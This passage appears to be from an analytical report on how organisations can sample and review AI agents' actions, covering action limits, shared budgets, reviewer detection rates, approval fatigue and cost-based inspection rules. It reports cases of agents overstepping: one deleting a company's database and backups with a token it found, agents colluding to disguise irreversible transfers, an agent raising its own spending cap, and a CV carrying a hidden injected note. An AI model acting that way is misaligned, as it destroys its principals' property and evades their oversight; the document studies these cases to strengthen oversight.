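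A limit is also easier to test than a prediction. Someone can try to make a forbidden transfer and see whether the system refuses it. In the hacking tests, trying to open an outside website from each test machine would probably have revealed the internet connection. Anthropic lists checking the routes to the internet beforehand among the measures that would have helped. The test has to cover the whole limit and be repeated whenever someone changes the settings. PocketOS's backups didn't limit the harm, because the agent's request deleted them too.

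Limits take work to maintain. Anthropic describes sandboxes, which isolate an agent from everything else, as safe but demanding, because people have to configure each new capability and any need for network access breaks the isolation. Auto mode uses a few simpler limits alongside its classifier. It lets a fixed list of read-only tools, such as file search, run without a check. It also allows edits to files inside the project without a check, because people can review and revert them later.

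Actions that can change the limits themselves belong in the dangerous group, even if they do no direct harm. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) divides agents' actions into twelve classes, ordered mainly by how reversible they are. Moving funds is the ninth class. The higher classes are regulatory filings, changes to permissions and infrastructure, and, at the top, creating other agents or giving them credentials. An agent that raises its own spending cap has not yet lost any money, but the $1,000 figure no longer holds for its later actions.

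### Harmless steps that add up

Limits on single actions do not always limit what a series of them can do. In the PocketOS case, the agent's search of the code for a token scored 0 for irreversibility because it only involved reading, yet it gave the agent the power to delete the database. Monetary unit sampling would never select an action with a possible harm of zero. For the same reason, the AICPA warns auditors to test accounts with zero balances separately.

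*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* notes that a system of agents can carry out composite actions that no single agent has permission for, such as when one agent retrieves data and others act on it.

Harm can accumulate even when every action is reasonable on its own. Mohammadi simulated a company with 50 purchasing agents, each allowed to place orders of up to $50,000, and a company-wide exposure limit of $250,000 per trading day. When a supplier's price rose suddenly, many agents bought at the same time. Every order was within its cap, so a reviewer who sampled the orders and judged each one separately would have found nothing wrong. But the company exceeded its limit in all 300 simulated runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. With 1,000 agents, the factor was 48.

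Mohammadi's remedy is a budget that all the agents share. Before each purchase, a program outside the agents' control adds the likely unrecoverable loss to a running total and refuses the purchase if the total would exceed the limit. None of the 300 runs with this budget exceeded the limit. Stopping the agents only after losses reached the limit worked less well, because the last purchases had already gone through. When there was a delay in noticing the losses, the total reached 2.2 times the limit.

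The shared budget let through only 14 percent of the purchases in the sudden rush, and the company might have wanted some of the rest. It also depends on knowing the harm in advance, just as grouping does. When colluding agents passed off final transfers as refundable, 77 percent of the runs exceeded the limit. When the price rise also made purchases harder to reverse, 59 percent did. These results come from a simulation with invented parameters, so the percentages would differ in a real company, but either failure could occur there.

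Some harmful sequences have no running total, and a reviewer can recognise them only by reading the steps together, which can undo much of the time saved by grouping. Suppose the organisation's million actions belong to 10,000 tasks of 100 steps each, and reviewers have to read every task that contains a dangerous action. They would read only 10,000 steps if the 10,000 dangerous actions filled 100 tasks, but all million if every task contained one. In the benchmark runs that Mohammadi studied, external effects were typically few and came near the end of a run, which is closer to the second case. As a compromise, reviewers could see each dangerous action with the steps that led up to it, but each review would then take longer than ten minutes.

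### Proving part of the work safe

The strictest way to put actions in the low-risk group is to prove that they cannot fail. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, combine proof with sampling to measure how often a computer program goes wrong. Suppose a proof covers all cases except a share w. Every failure must then lie in the unproved part, so the overall failure rate is

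p = w × (failure rate in the unproved part)

To rule out an overall rate of p, the tester only has to rule out a rate of p/w in the unproved part. By the rule of three, that takes 3 ÷ (p/w) clean checks, or

n ≈ 3w/p

Without a proof, ruling out a failure rate of 1 in a billion takes three billion checks with no failures. A proof that covers all but 1 case in 1,000 reduces this to three million checks of the unproved cases, and a proof that covers all but 1 in a million reduces it to 3,000. If the unproved share is no larger than the failure limit p, the tester needs no checks, because the program would meet the limit even if it failed in every unproved case.

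One illustration is a simple safety monitor that receives a number and can fail only if the number is 50 or more, which is true of about 0.6 percent of its inputs. A solver, a program that settles logical questions, can prove in a single step that the monitor cannot fail on any smaller number. The tester then samples only from the larger numbers, where each draw is about 175 times as informative as a draw from all inputs.

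The saving is smaller for agents at work, because dangerous actions arrive only as fast as the work produces them. Suppose the organisation wants to rule out a 1 in a billion chance of catastrophe per action, and has proved that only 1 percent of its agents' actions could cause one. The number of clean checks it needs falls from three billion to 30 million. But the agents take only 10,000 dangerous actions a year, so collecting 30 million would still take three thousand years. The proof reduces the number of reviews by a factor of 100 but doesn't shorten the wait. A software tester can avoid the wait by generating as many doubtful inputs as needed, but an organisation could do this for agents only in simulation.

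Proofs of this kind are available for a fairly narrow class of programs. Ray and Thakkar's tool handles programs that always give the same output for the same input, work with whole numbers and have a precise definition of failure. The tester also has to know how often each input occurs in practice. Ray and Thakkar could evaluate 126 of the 601 programs they took from a standard collection. The others used features that the tool does not support, had no varying inputs, crashed during analysis or ran for too long. The tool determined the exact failure rate for 59 of the 126. The collection does not include input frequencies, so Ray and Thakkar had to assume them.

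An AI agent meets almost none of these conditions. It can respond to the same request in different ways, nobody knows the distribution of future requests, and "acceptable" has no precise definition for most of its actions. The effect of a command can also depend on systems that the proof does not describe, such as a cloud provider's storage.

The ordinary software around an agent is a better candidate. A payment tool that should reject any amount above $1,000 may be a few lines of code that compare whole numbers, and a solver can check those lines for every possible input. If the agent has no other way to make a payment, this would establish the $1,000 limit without anyone having to predict what the agent will do.

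## How reviewer mistakes limit both sampling and full review

All the sample sizes so far assume that expert reviewers recognise every bad action they examine, but in practice they overlook some. The **detection rate**, s, is the chance that a reviewer recognises a bad action when examining it. With a detection rate of 80 percent, a reviewer misses one bad action in five. Checking more actions can make up for these misses when certifying an error rate, but not when looking for a single bad action in a batch.

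### The formula for a fallible reviewer

A randomly chosen action is bad with probability p, and the reviewer recognises a bad one with probability s, so each check turns up a bad action with probability sp. The sample comes out clean with probability (1 − sp)^n, and setting this to 5 percent gives

n ≈ 3/(sp)

If the reviewer catches 80 percent of the bad actions they check (s = 0.8), certifying an error rate below 1 percent takes 373 clean checks instead of 299 and costs the example organisation $7,460 instead of $5,980. If the reviewer stops at 299 anyway, a process with exactly 1 percent bad actions passes 9 percent of the time. With s at 0.5, it passes 22 percent of the time.

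Plant-health inspectors take larger samples to allow for infested units they fail to recognise, much as nuclear inspectors allow for instruments that can miss a small removal of material. The IPPC calls the share of infested units that inspectors recognise the "efficacy of detection". It advises authorities not to assume that this is 100 percent, because some pests are hard to see, some infected plants show no symptoms, and inspectors make mistakes. To detect an infestation of 0.1 percent in a large consignment, inspectors need to examine 2,995 units if they recognise every infested unit, 3,744 if they recognise 80 percent of them and 29,956 if they recognise 10 percent.

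The correction works only while there are more actions left to check. In a batch of N actions, the reviewer finds a particular bad one if the sample includes it and the reviewer recognises it, which has probability s × n/N. The chance of missing all D bad actions is therefore at most (1 − s × n/N)^D. This table gives the share of the batch to review for 95 percent confidence, or the confidence that full review provides where 95 percent is out of reach:

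| Critical count (D) | Perfect reviewer | s = 0.8 | s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | impossible (full review gives 80%) | impossible (50%) |
| 2 | 78% | 97% | impossible (75%) |
| 3 | 63% | 79% | impossible (87.5%) |
| 10 | 26% | 32% | 52% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.9% |

If one bad action can cause an unacceptable loss, the example organisation can spend $20 million on reading everything and still have a 1 in 5 chance of missing that action.

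The PCAOB standard distinguishes two ways a review can fail. **Sampling risk** is the risk that an auditor who tests a sample reaches a different conclusion than the same test would give on every item. It shrinks as the sample grows. **Nonsampling risk** covers everything else, and examining every item does not reduce it. An auditor may fail to notice that a document is false, or may choose a test that cannot reveal the error. For example, asking customers to confirm the debts recorded in a company's books will never reveal an unrecorded debt.

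Reviewers of agents can make the same two mistakes. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an agent's action may not be in the action itself. It also cites work showing that the action a user approves can differ from the one the agent executes. A reviewer who reads only the approved command will never detect that kind of error, however carefully they read. The PCAOB holds, in wording that applies until December 15, 2026, that good planning and supervision can make nonsampling risk negligible. That may be true of an audit firm with decades of practice, but few organisations have much experience of reviewing agents.

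### Two reviewers and the errors they both miss

If two experts who each detect 80 percent of problems review the same action independently, the chance that both miss a problem is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent. Together they find 96 percent of bad actions. Having two people read everything would cost the example organisation $40 million, but it would make it possible again to detect a single bad action with 95 percent confidence.

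The 96 percent figure assumes that the two experts make mistakes independently. Suppose instead that a tenth of bad actions look harmless to every expert, and that each expert recognises eight in nine of the rest. Each expert still catches 80 percent of bad actions, but two together catch only 89 percent, and even a hundred could not catch more than 90 percent.

*In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic* (Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people miss the same target twice. Participants looked for a letter T among Ls and saw each display twice, usually far apart in a sequence of 400. The probability of missing a T both times would be the product of the two miss rates if misses were pure chance, while anyone who missed a T once would miss it again if the display alone determined misses. The results lay 20 percent of the way from the first prediction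 to the second when the T stood apart from other letters, and 30 percent when it was in a cluster. If two reviewers' misses overlapped to the same degree, and each reviewer detected 80 percent of bad actions, together they would find 91 to 93 percent, compared with 96 percent if their misses were independent.

Much of the repetition in missed targets comes from targets that are hard to see. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, people missed the same target on both viewings almost twice as often as expected by chance (12.8 percent versus 6.8 percent), and the effect was strongest for the less visible targets. In a review of an agent's actions, the equivalent of a faint target might be a command that is dangerous only because of a setting in another system, if neither reviewer thinks to check that setting.

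Those experiments tested one person twice. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, tested pairs searching for a letter E in simulated mammograms. People working alone found 40 percent of the targets, and two of them working independently would have found 65 percent. Pairs who could not see each other's marks found 71 percent, because their members individually found slightly more than the solo workers did. That was still a little below the 73 percent expected from the members' own detection rates if they had missed targets independently. In a further experiment, the second inspector could see the first one's marks and spent significantly less time searching. An organisation that pays for a second review should therefore hide the first verdict from the second reviewer.

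Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cite an earlier experiment in which two searchers tended to miss the same targets. They call double reading a particularly poor remedy for the misses that occur when targets are rare.

### Why people miss rare things

In the best-known experiment on rare targets, from 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search displays somewhat like airport baggage X-rays and varied how often a display contained a target. According to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants missed 7 percent of targets when half the displays contained one, 16 percent when a tenth did and 30 percent when only 1 in 100 did. The researchers attributed the increase to people giving up each search sooner after many displays without a target.

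Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, doubted that people who missed rare targets had failed to see them. Their 20 participants looked for tools among toys, clothes and other objects, and half the participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer. As tools became rare, misses rose from 10 to 31 percent without the key but only from 4 to 10 percent with it, and the smaller increase was not statistically significant. Many participants had noticed the tool but had already pressed "absent" out of habit. This habit may explain errors in a task with answers every few seconds, but it can't explain them in a ten-minute review. Chen and Howe report that in harder searches, letting people correct or confirm their answers did not eliminate the rise in misses when targets were rare.

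In the study most relevant to expert review, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 normal ones into the routine work of 14 hospital radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3 to 1 percent. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the inserted cancers. When six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12 percent. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in routine work.

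The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is an unlikely explanation, because the radiologists believed the clinic cases were real patients and would, if anything, have tried harder with them. In the study, experienced specialists doing their normal job detected about 70 percent of the cancers.

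Detection rates can fall much lower for very rare targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-search game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. The paper itself, *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), reports that the logarithm of an item's frequency accounted for 92 percent of the variation in how often players found it. Because detection depended on how often each kind of item appeared, a reviewer who often finds clumsy code may still miss a single leaked password.

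If reviewers of agents behaved like these players, certifying lower error limits would take far more checks than the rule of three implies. Certifying a rate below 1 percent would take about 330 checks at a detection rate of 92 percent, and certifying a rate below 0.1 percent would take about 11,000 at a detection rate of 27 percent. That is 34 times as many checks, while the rule of three implies ten times as many. These figures are only an illustration, because a game is weak evidence about professionals, but they show why a detection rate measured on common errors may be far too high for rare ones.

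The effect is not universal. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rarer lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy. People can also react to rarity in the opposite way, by broadening what they count as a target. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) examines whether feedback determines which reaction occurs. Reviewers who broadened what they count as a bad action would raise more false alarms, which make good processes fail the test.

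### How well people review the work of AI agents

In the largest experiment on agent actions, Anthropic compared its classifier with 1,053 paid testers, who blocked 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands. The testers did coding tasks with an agent that asked permission before running commands, and partway through each session the experimenters replaced the text of one request with a dangerous command. About 17 percent of testers refused it when it came early in a session, and about 5 percent refused it after 50 or more requests. Anthropic calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue".

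If the example organisation's reviewers detected only 13.6 percent of bad actions, they would need about 2,200 clean checks to establish a 1 percent limit. Even if they read all million actions and found nothing wrong, they could rule out only 21 or more bad ones with 95 percent confidence. But an expert with ten minutes for one action should do much better than these testers, who worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at stake and had not been told that the study was about dangerous commands. The experiment measured how often people notice danger while working on something else, which is how most permission requests reach them in real life.

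Anthropic also reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of permission requests. This rate is almost no evidence of how well they detect bad commands, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent if 1 command in 1,000 were bad. Users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for whole pieces of work, which is more informative because it shows that they don't approve everything automatically. However, they may have more reasons to change a plan than to refuse a command.

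People do even worse when the agent itself is misleading them. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people did ordinary tasks, such as choosing the best job applicant, with an agent that an attacker had compromised. In one scenario, a note hidden in a CV biased the agent's recommendation. Only 8.6 percent of participants perceived an attack and 2.7 percent identified it correctly, although 75 percent had said they were confident of perceiving AI risks. Technical experts were sometimes easier to fool because they trusted the agent's process and looked less closely at its content. The attacks were deliberate, so the results do not give a detection rate for accidental mistakes.

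*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) had the same participants do some tasks on manipulative websites themselves and supervise an agent doing others. As supervisors, they watched a recording of the agent and could pause it or skip an action they disagreed with. A recording makes the test the same for everyone, but it removes the waiting and unpredictable behaviour that make real supervision tiring. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* summarises research on this kind of supervision as showing that it helps people avoid manipulation but also narrows their attention and adds to their mental load.

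Software teams show signs of the same problems. In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), practitioners said that how closely they watch an agent depends on how risky the task feels, how much they trust the agent, how much time they have and how tired they are. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites research in which developers skipped critical review of AI-written code and rated it more secure than human code, despite evidence to the contrary. Neither paper gives a detection rate, so an organisation that needs one for its own experts will have to measure it.

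### Careful review of a sample or a quick look at everything

Suppose the example organisation can afford $2 million of review, or about 16,700 hours. Its experts can spend ten minutes on each of 100,000 randomly chosen actions, or one minute on each of the million. The chance of finding any particular bad action is the share of actions reviewed multiplied by the detection rate, s. Ten-minute reviews cover 10 percent of the actions, so if their detection rate is 0.8, the chance is 8 percent. One-minute reviews cover every action, so they have a better chance if their detection rate is above 8 percent.

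The table compares careful review with the quick look, whose detection rate is assumed to be either 5 or 30 percent. The lower rate matches that of Anthropic's testers late in their sessions, and the higher rate is a guess at what an alert expert might manage.

| | Careful review of 100,000 (s = 0.8) | Quick look at all (s = 0.3) | Quick look at all (s = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected finds if 10,000 actions are bad | 800 | 3,000 | 500 |
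| Chance of finding a single catastrophic action | 8% | 30% | 5% |

If 1 percent of actions are bad, all three reviews are practically certain to reveal the problem, so the organisation can learn about it for far less than $2 million. Certifying a 1 percent limit takes 373 careful checks, or 62 hours. At a detection rate of 30 percent, about 1,000 quick looks would support the same certificate in 17 hours. But that saving is risky, because if the quick looks' true detection rate is 5 percent, a process at the limit passes 61 percent of the time. If careful reviewers detect 70 percent of errors instead of the assumed 80, such a process passes only 7 percent of the time. For common errors, the careful sample is worth the extra 45 hours.

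Carefully reviewing a tenth of the actions gives at most a 10 percent chance of catching a single catastrophic one. A quick look at every action by alert reviewers raises that chance to 30 percent, which is still a poor safeguard. The quick look will also miss an action that seems normal until someone traces its effects. The careful sample needed for the certificate takes well under 1 percent of the review hours, so the organisation can do that first and spend the remaining hours on the quick look.

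Reviewers who believe that errors are rare may check each item more quickly without deciding to. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* reanalyses two studies in which experienced radiologists read chest X-rays after hearing how many were abnormal. They spent 8 to 10 seconds on a normal image when they expected 30 percent to be abnormal, and 17 to 18 seconds when they expected 73 percent.

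### Measuring the detection rate with planted errors

An organisation can measure s by planting bad actions among real actions and counting how many the reviewers find. If they find all 14 of 14 planted actions, it can claim a detection rate above 80 percent with 95 percent confidence, because a reviewer with a rate of exactly 80 percent would find all 14 only 4 percent of the time. If they find 40 out of 50, the best estimate is 80 percent but the lower limit is about 68 percent. Using that lower limit in the formula raises the sample for a 1 percent certificate to about 440 checks. The chance of a false pass can then be as high as 10 percent, because either the test of the reviewers or the test of the agents could be wrong.

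Airports already do something similar, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026). Scanners insert images of guns or explosives into scans of real bags, tell screeners at once when they have spotted a fake, and record each person's performance. Screeners who fall below a set standard have to retrain. Evans and colleagues suggest a similar audit for breast screening, though they found it laborious to invent names and histories for the test cases and keep them out of official records. Planting commands is easier if only the text shown to the reviewer is changed, as in Anthropic's experiment, because approving it then runs nothing dangerous.

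Planted errors also change the reviewer behaviour they are meant to measure, because they make bad actions less rare. In experiments by Becker and colleagues, adding displays with known targets improved detection of the real targets. But when people searched for both a T and an O, and every planted target was a T, they became no better at finding the O. An organisation that plants only deleted files may therefore get a good detection rate for deleted files and learn nothing about how well reviewers detect leaked passwords. Planting many errors can also increase false alarms. Chen and Howe raised the share of displays with a target from 4 to 44 percent, and in their more realistic experiment false alarms rose along with correct detections.

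The main objection to the method is that planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) shows how much the choice of errors can matter when the reviewers are AI models. One model always found all five textbook bugs planted in short programs, such as a loop that ends one step too late. For bugs that break a trade's conventions, such as a flat tax rate where the law sets brackets, detection ranged from 0 to 100 percent, depending on the bug and the model. A person who doesn't know tax law would presumably miss the tax bug. Anthropic's planted commands were clearly dangerous, so its testers might have caught even fewer subtle ones.

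Real errors from the past make better test cases than invented ones. Evans and colleagues inserted some mammograms that a radiologist had passed as normal one or two years before another scan revealed the cancer. An organisation could likewise plant copies of bad actions that its own reviewers once approved. But somebody eventually discovered these errors, so the measured detection rate may still overstate how often reviewers catch the kinds of error that nobody has yet noticed.

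## When sampling costs less than reviewing everything or nothing

So far, the organisation has chosen its tolerable loss by judgement. It can also calculate one from the price of review, since there is no point in paying more for checks than they save. The statistician W. Edwards Deming made this comparison for factories deciding whether to test the parts they buy.

### Deming's all-or-none rule

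Let k1 be the cost of reviewing one action, and k2 the harm a bad action does if nobody stops it. If a share p of actions is bad, each review costs k1 and saves p × k2 on average. The two are equal at the **break-even rate**:

p = k1/k2

If the error rate is higher than this, every review saves more than it costs, so the organisation should review everything. If the rate is lower, every review loses money, and it should review nothing. Reviewing a random half of the actions brings half the gain or half the loss, so it is never the cheapest choice.

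If each review costs $20, the break-even rate is 2 percent for bad actions that do $1,000 of harm and 0.02 percent for those that do $100,000. The rate is higher when reviewers miss some bad actions. If they recognise only 80 percent of them, each review prevents 80 percent as much harm on average, and the 2 percent rate rises to 2.5 percent.

*Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005), a newsletter from the consultancy SPC for Excel, gives two of Deming's examples. In the first, a television maker tested every integrated circuit it bought. Each test cost 30 cents and repairing a set with a faulty circuit cost $30, so the break-even rate was 1 faulty circuit in 100. Only 15 in 100,000 were faulty, and with 60 circuits in each set, the company was wasting nearly $18 per television. In the second, a department store spent 25 cents to check a transaction and $500 to correct a mistake later, so the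 break-even rate was 1 in 2,000. The actual rate was 1 in 1,000, so checking every transaction was cheapest.

The television maker tested every finished set and would find a bad circuit then, so it could count the harm as a $30 repair. An organisation with no such final test for its agents' actions has to count all the harm a bad action might do to its customers.

Deming wanted factories to improve until they could stop inspecting. Papadakis, a quality supervisor in manufacturing, analysed several industrial cases and found that full inspection saved money where the rule called for it. But in several of them the process never improved enough for full inspection to stop.

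### What the rule assumes

The all-or-nothing rule depends on two conditions. Actions must go wrong independently at the same known rate, and the total cost must be the sum of a separate cost for each action, calculated the same way every time. Reviewing one action then gives no information about the others and doesn't change their costs, so the same comparison determines whether to review each one. Statisticians have proved that under these conditions no inspection plan beats the better of reviewing everything and reviewing nothing. This remains true if the inspectors make mistakes, as long as the mistakes are independent.

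Agents' work can break both conditions. Costs do not simply add up if a reviewer who has spent half an hour understanding one task can check its other steps in a minute each, or if a company could survive nine bad actions but not ten. Errors are not independent if they share a cause. A wrong setting in one session may spoil dozens of commands, so finding one bad command is a good reason to read the others in that session. In either case, the cheapest plan may be to review some actions and leave the rest.

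The rule also requires numbers that few organisations have. Puntel (1995), in *Sampling Plan for Incoming Material Inspection at Sanden*, considered it for a maker of car air-conditioning compressors and found it impractical there. Estimating p requires inspecting many parts before deciding whether to inspect at all. Estimating k2 requires figures from several departments, and the same analyst can get very different answers by counting slightly different costs. Puntel expected an analyst in doubt to overestimate k2, which would make full inspection the usual choice.

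### Mood's result

In 1943 Alexander Mood proved that if each action in a batch goes wrong independently with a known probability, the number of bad actions in the sample is independent of the number in the rest of the batch, which seems to make sampling pointless.

Suppose that each of 1,000 actions independently has a 1 percent chance of being bad, and a reviewer checks 100 of them. The other 900 contain nine bad actions on average, whether the sample contained none or five. If the organisation pays for sampling so that it can reject batches with bad samples, then, as Puntel puts it, the accepted lots will be no better than the rejected ones.

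Case and Keats, two industrial engineers, compared five assumptions about how the number of defects varies between batches, and found that this one makes sampling useless. It was popular anyway, and Keats (1983) complained in *An Investigation of Cost Ratios for Use with a Modified Guthrie-Johns Model* that some researchers had missed Mood's theorem and were still using this assumption to design sampling plans.

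The theorem does not conflict with the rule of three, which applies when the error rate is unknown. Suppose a process is equally likely to have an error rate of 0.1 percent or 2 percent. Before any checks, the expected rate is 1.05 percent, or about 10,500 bad actions in a million. A sample of 299 actions with no errors is over 300 times as likely to come from the better process as from the worse one, so it lowers the expected rate to 0.11 percent. If the rate were already known to be 1.05 percent, the same sample would not lower the estimate.

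This also explains why SPC for Excel cautions that "no inspection" does not mean never looking. A factory still has to inspect enough to know that its supplier's process is stable. Puntel objects that Mood's theorem counts equally against the control charts Deming recommended for this, since they use samples too. But people use control charts because the rate might change, and nobody can be certain of a rate that might change. The same is true of the error rate of an agent whose developer updates the underlying model every few months.

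### How the cheapest sample grows

When the error rate is uncertain, a sample justifies its cost by improving the choice between reviewing everything and reviewing nothing. Thyregod (1971), in *Bayesian Single Sampling Acceptance Plans for Finite Lot Sizes*, credits Guthrie and Johns with introducing the standard cost model for this in 1959. The Danish statistician Anders Hald developed it over the following two decades. The model adds up the cost of checking the sample, the harm from bad items in accepted batches and the cost of dealing with rejected batches. It averages this total over a prior for the error rate, then finds the sample size and pass mark that minimize it. For agents, rejecting a batch can mean that experts review the rest of it before it takes effect.

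Suppose the process is equally likely to have an error rate of 0.1 percent or 2 percent. Each bad action does $2,000 of harm and each review costs $20, so the break-even rate is 1 percent. For a million actions, reviewing nothing costs $21 million on average and reviewing everything costs $20 million. An organisation that knew the error rate would accept the batch at 0.1 percent, losing $2 million to errors, and spend $20 million reviewing it at 2 percent. Its average cost would be $11 million, $9 million less than reviewing everything, so knowing the rate is worth up to $9 million. If reviewers catch every error, the cheapest plan is to check about 1,160 actions and accept the batch if no more than seven are bad. The expected cost of this plan is within $12,000 of the $11 million.

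Here, the plan of 299 clean checks sends the good process to full review 26 percent of the time, which raises the expected cost by about $2.35 million. Hald (1978), in *On the Statistical Theory of Sampling Inspection by Attributes*, advised using plans with fixed risks of error only as a last resort, because the acceptable risk should depend on the size of the batch and the costs. This advice is sound for an organisation making its own decisions, but not for a certificate meant for outsiders, who may not accept the organisation's prior.

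A wrong decision costs more in a larger batch, which justifies a larger sample. In this example, the sample grows only logarithmically, by about 320 checks for each tenfold increase in batch size. The growth is this slow because the two processes are so far apart that the chance of confusing them falls exponentially with the number of checks.

Square-root growth comes from a prior that allows rates close to break-even. Suppose that every error rate from 0 to 2 percent is equally likely. After n checks, the estimated rate is typically off by an amount proportional to 1/√n. A wrong decision is likely only if the true rate lies within about that distance of the break-even rate, and the chance of this is also proportional to 1/√n. When it happens, the loss per action is proportional to the distance, which is 1/√n again. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss per action proportional to 1/n,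 so the extra cost of a plan is

a × n + b × N/n

where a is the net cost of a check and b depends on the prior and the harm. The total is smallest at

n = √(bN/a)

In the example, a is only $5 because a $20 check replaces an average loss of $15 that even a perfectly informed organisation would have had on that action, through review or harm. With b at $495, the cheapest sample for a million actions is about 9,950.

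| Actions in the batch | Cheapest sample if the rate is 0.1% or 2% | Cheapest sample if any rate from 0 to 2% is equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1,160 | 9,950 |
| 10,000,000 | 1,480 | 31,500 |
| 100,000,000 | 1,810 | 99,500 |

At the square-root optimum, the organisation loses as much on sampling as on wrong decisions. Hald reports the same equality for large batches with a continuous prior. Thyregod's worked example shows the 1/n decline: increasing the sample from 14 checks to 29 reduces the expected loss per item from 0.0092 to 0.0050 in the example's units. Thyregod also proved, for a broad family of cases, that the sample size with the lowest total cost never has to shrink as the batch grows.

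Some organisations minimise cost but also require a fixed chance, such as 5 percent, that a batch at a stated limit will pass. How their samples grow again depends on the prior. *Single Sampling Inspection Plans with Specified Acceptance Probability and Minimum Average Costs* (1964), a report from the University of Copenhagen, found logarithmic growth when the process has only two possible rates. Hald found the same for a process that normally runs at one known good rate, where the only reason to sample is to catch the occasional batch made while something was broken. But with a continuous prior that includes the limit, the sample has to grow with N^(2/3), because the plan rejects many batches that are slightly better than the limit and only a larger sample can reduce this waste. A hundredfold increase in work then requires about 22 times as many checks, compared with ten times as many under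 the unrestricted plan.

The square root is correct if error rates near the break-even rate are plausible, and the logarithm if a clear gap separates good processes from bad ones. In Hald's experience, continuous priors were usually more realistic. They seem likely to be more realistic for agents too, since agents' error rates vary with the task, the tools and the wording of the instructions.

Getting the sample size somewhat wrong adds little cost. In the square-root example, a sample twice or half the best size raises the extra cost from about $100,000 to $124,000, on a total of around $15 million. Hald concluded that choosing the right model matters more than knowing its parameters precisely. Even so, industry was slow to adopt the theory. Keats blamed the number of costs users must supply, as many as nine in the fuller versions, when a factory can usually measure only a few of them.

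### A $10 million failure

In all these examples, bad actions are fairly common and each does fairly little harm. Suppose instead that each bad action by the example organisation's agents does $10 million of harm. The break-even rate is then $20 divided by $10 million, or two bad actions in a million. Reviewing the year's work costs $20 million, the same as the harm from two bad actions, so the organisation should review everything if it expects more than two and nothing if it expects fewer.

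Sampling is a poor way to find out which case applies. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a batch has fewer than two bad actions (a critical count of 2) requires an error-free review of 78 percent of the work, which costs $15.5 million. Showing that the process has an error rate below two in a million requires 1.5 million error-free checks, which is more actions than the agents take in a year.

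The critical count in this calculation comes from the price of review:

D = cost of full review ÷ harm of one failure

This is the critical count for a tolerable loss equal to the cost of full review. For a million actions at $20 a check, it gives:

| Harm from one bad action | D | Checks for a verdict on the batch | Checks for a claim about the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 20,000 | 150 | 150 |
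| $10,000 | 2,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| $100,000 | 200 | 14,900 | 15,000 |
| $1,000,000 | 20 | 139,000 | 150,000 |
| $10,000,000 | 2 | 776,000 | 1,500,000 |

In money terms, the last column means that showing a process is good enough to leave alone costs three times the harm of a single failure, whatever the price of a review. Ruling out the break-even rate p takes 3/p checks, or 3 × k2/k1, which cost 3 × k2 at k1 each. That is $3,000 if a failure costs $1,000, and $30 million if it costs $10 million. Sampling saves a lot only if this cost is small compared with that of full review, which means D must be much larger than 3.

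Sampling to answer a cruder question can still be worthwhile when D is small. Suppose each failure costs $10 million, and the organisation is sure that its agents cause either one failure in ten million actions or one in 100,000, with even odds. It can have experts check 300,000 actions before they take effect, and review the rest only if they find a failure. The checks would find no failures 97 percent of the time at the lower rate and 5 percent of the time at the higher one. The expected cost of this plan is about $15 million, compared with $20 million for reviewing everything and about $50 million for reviewing nothing. But the saving depends on ruling out rates between those two. If the true rate were three in a million, 300,000 checks would find no failures 41 percent of the time.

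The organisation will usually have to choose between reviewing everything and reviewing nothing on weak evidence. If it reviews everything and the agents would have caused no failures, it wastes $20 million. If it reviews nothing and they cause five, it loses $50 million to save $20 million. The break-even rule also compares only average costs, so a company that a single $10 million loss would bankrupt should count the harm as more than $10 million, which lowers its break-even rate.

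### Reviews that come too late

Deming's rule assumes that a review prevents the harm from any error it finds. This is true when a factory tests a circuit before installing it and so avoids a later repair. But a reviewer who reads an agent's log the next morning cannot bring back a deleted database, so k2 should include only the harm that a review can still prevent.

If a late review could recover 30 percent of a $10 million loss, for instance through a partial backup, the break-even rate would rise from two to 6.7 in a million. If it could recover nothing, there would be no break-even rate, and the review would not be worth doing to prevent harm even if the agent failed every day. The organisation might still learn from it how to avoid the next failure, but a modest sample or customer complaints may be enough for that.

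Reviewing every irreversible action therefore means approving each one before it runs. At ten minutes an action, the agents would spend at least 167,000 hours a year waiting, on top of the experts' time. If each wait costs the business $5, k1 rises to $25 and the break-even rate rises to 2.5 in a million. Sampling has the same timing problem, because a verdict on a batch can prevent harm only from actions that haven't run yet. Code changes can wait in a queue until the reviewer has finished the sample, but commands on a live server usually can't.

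### What cheap automated review changes

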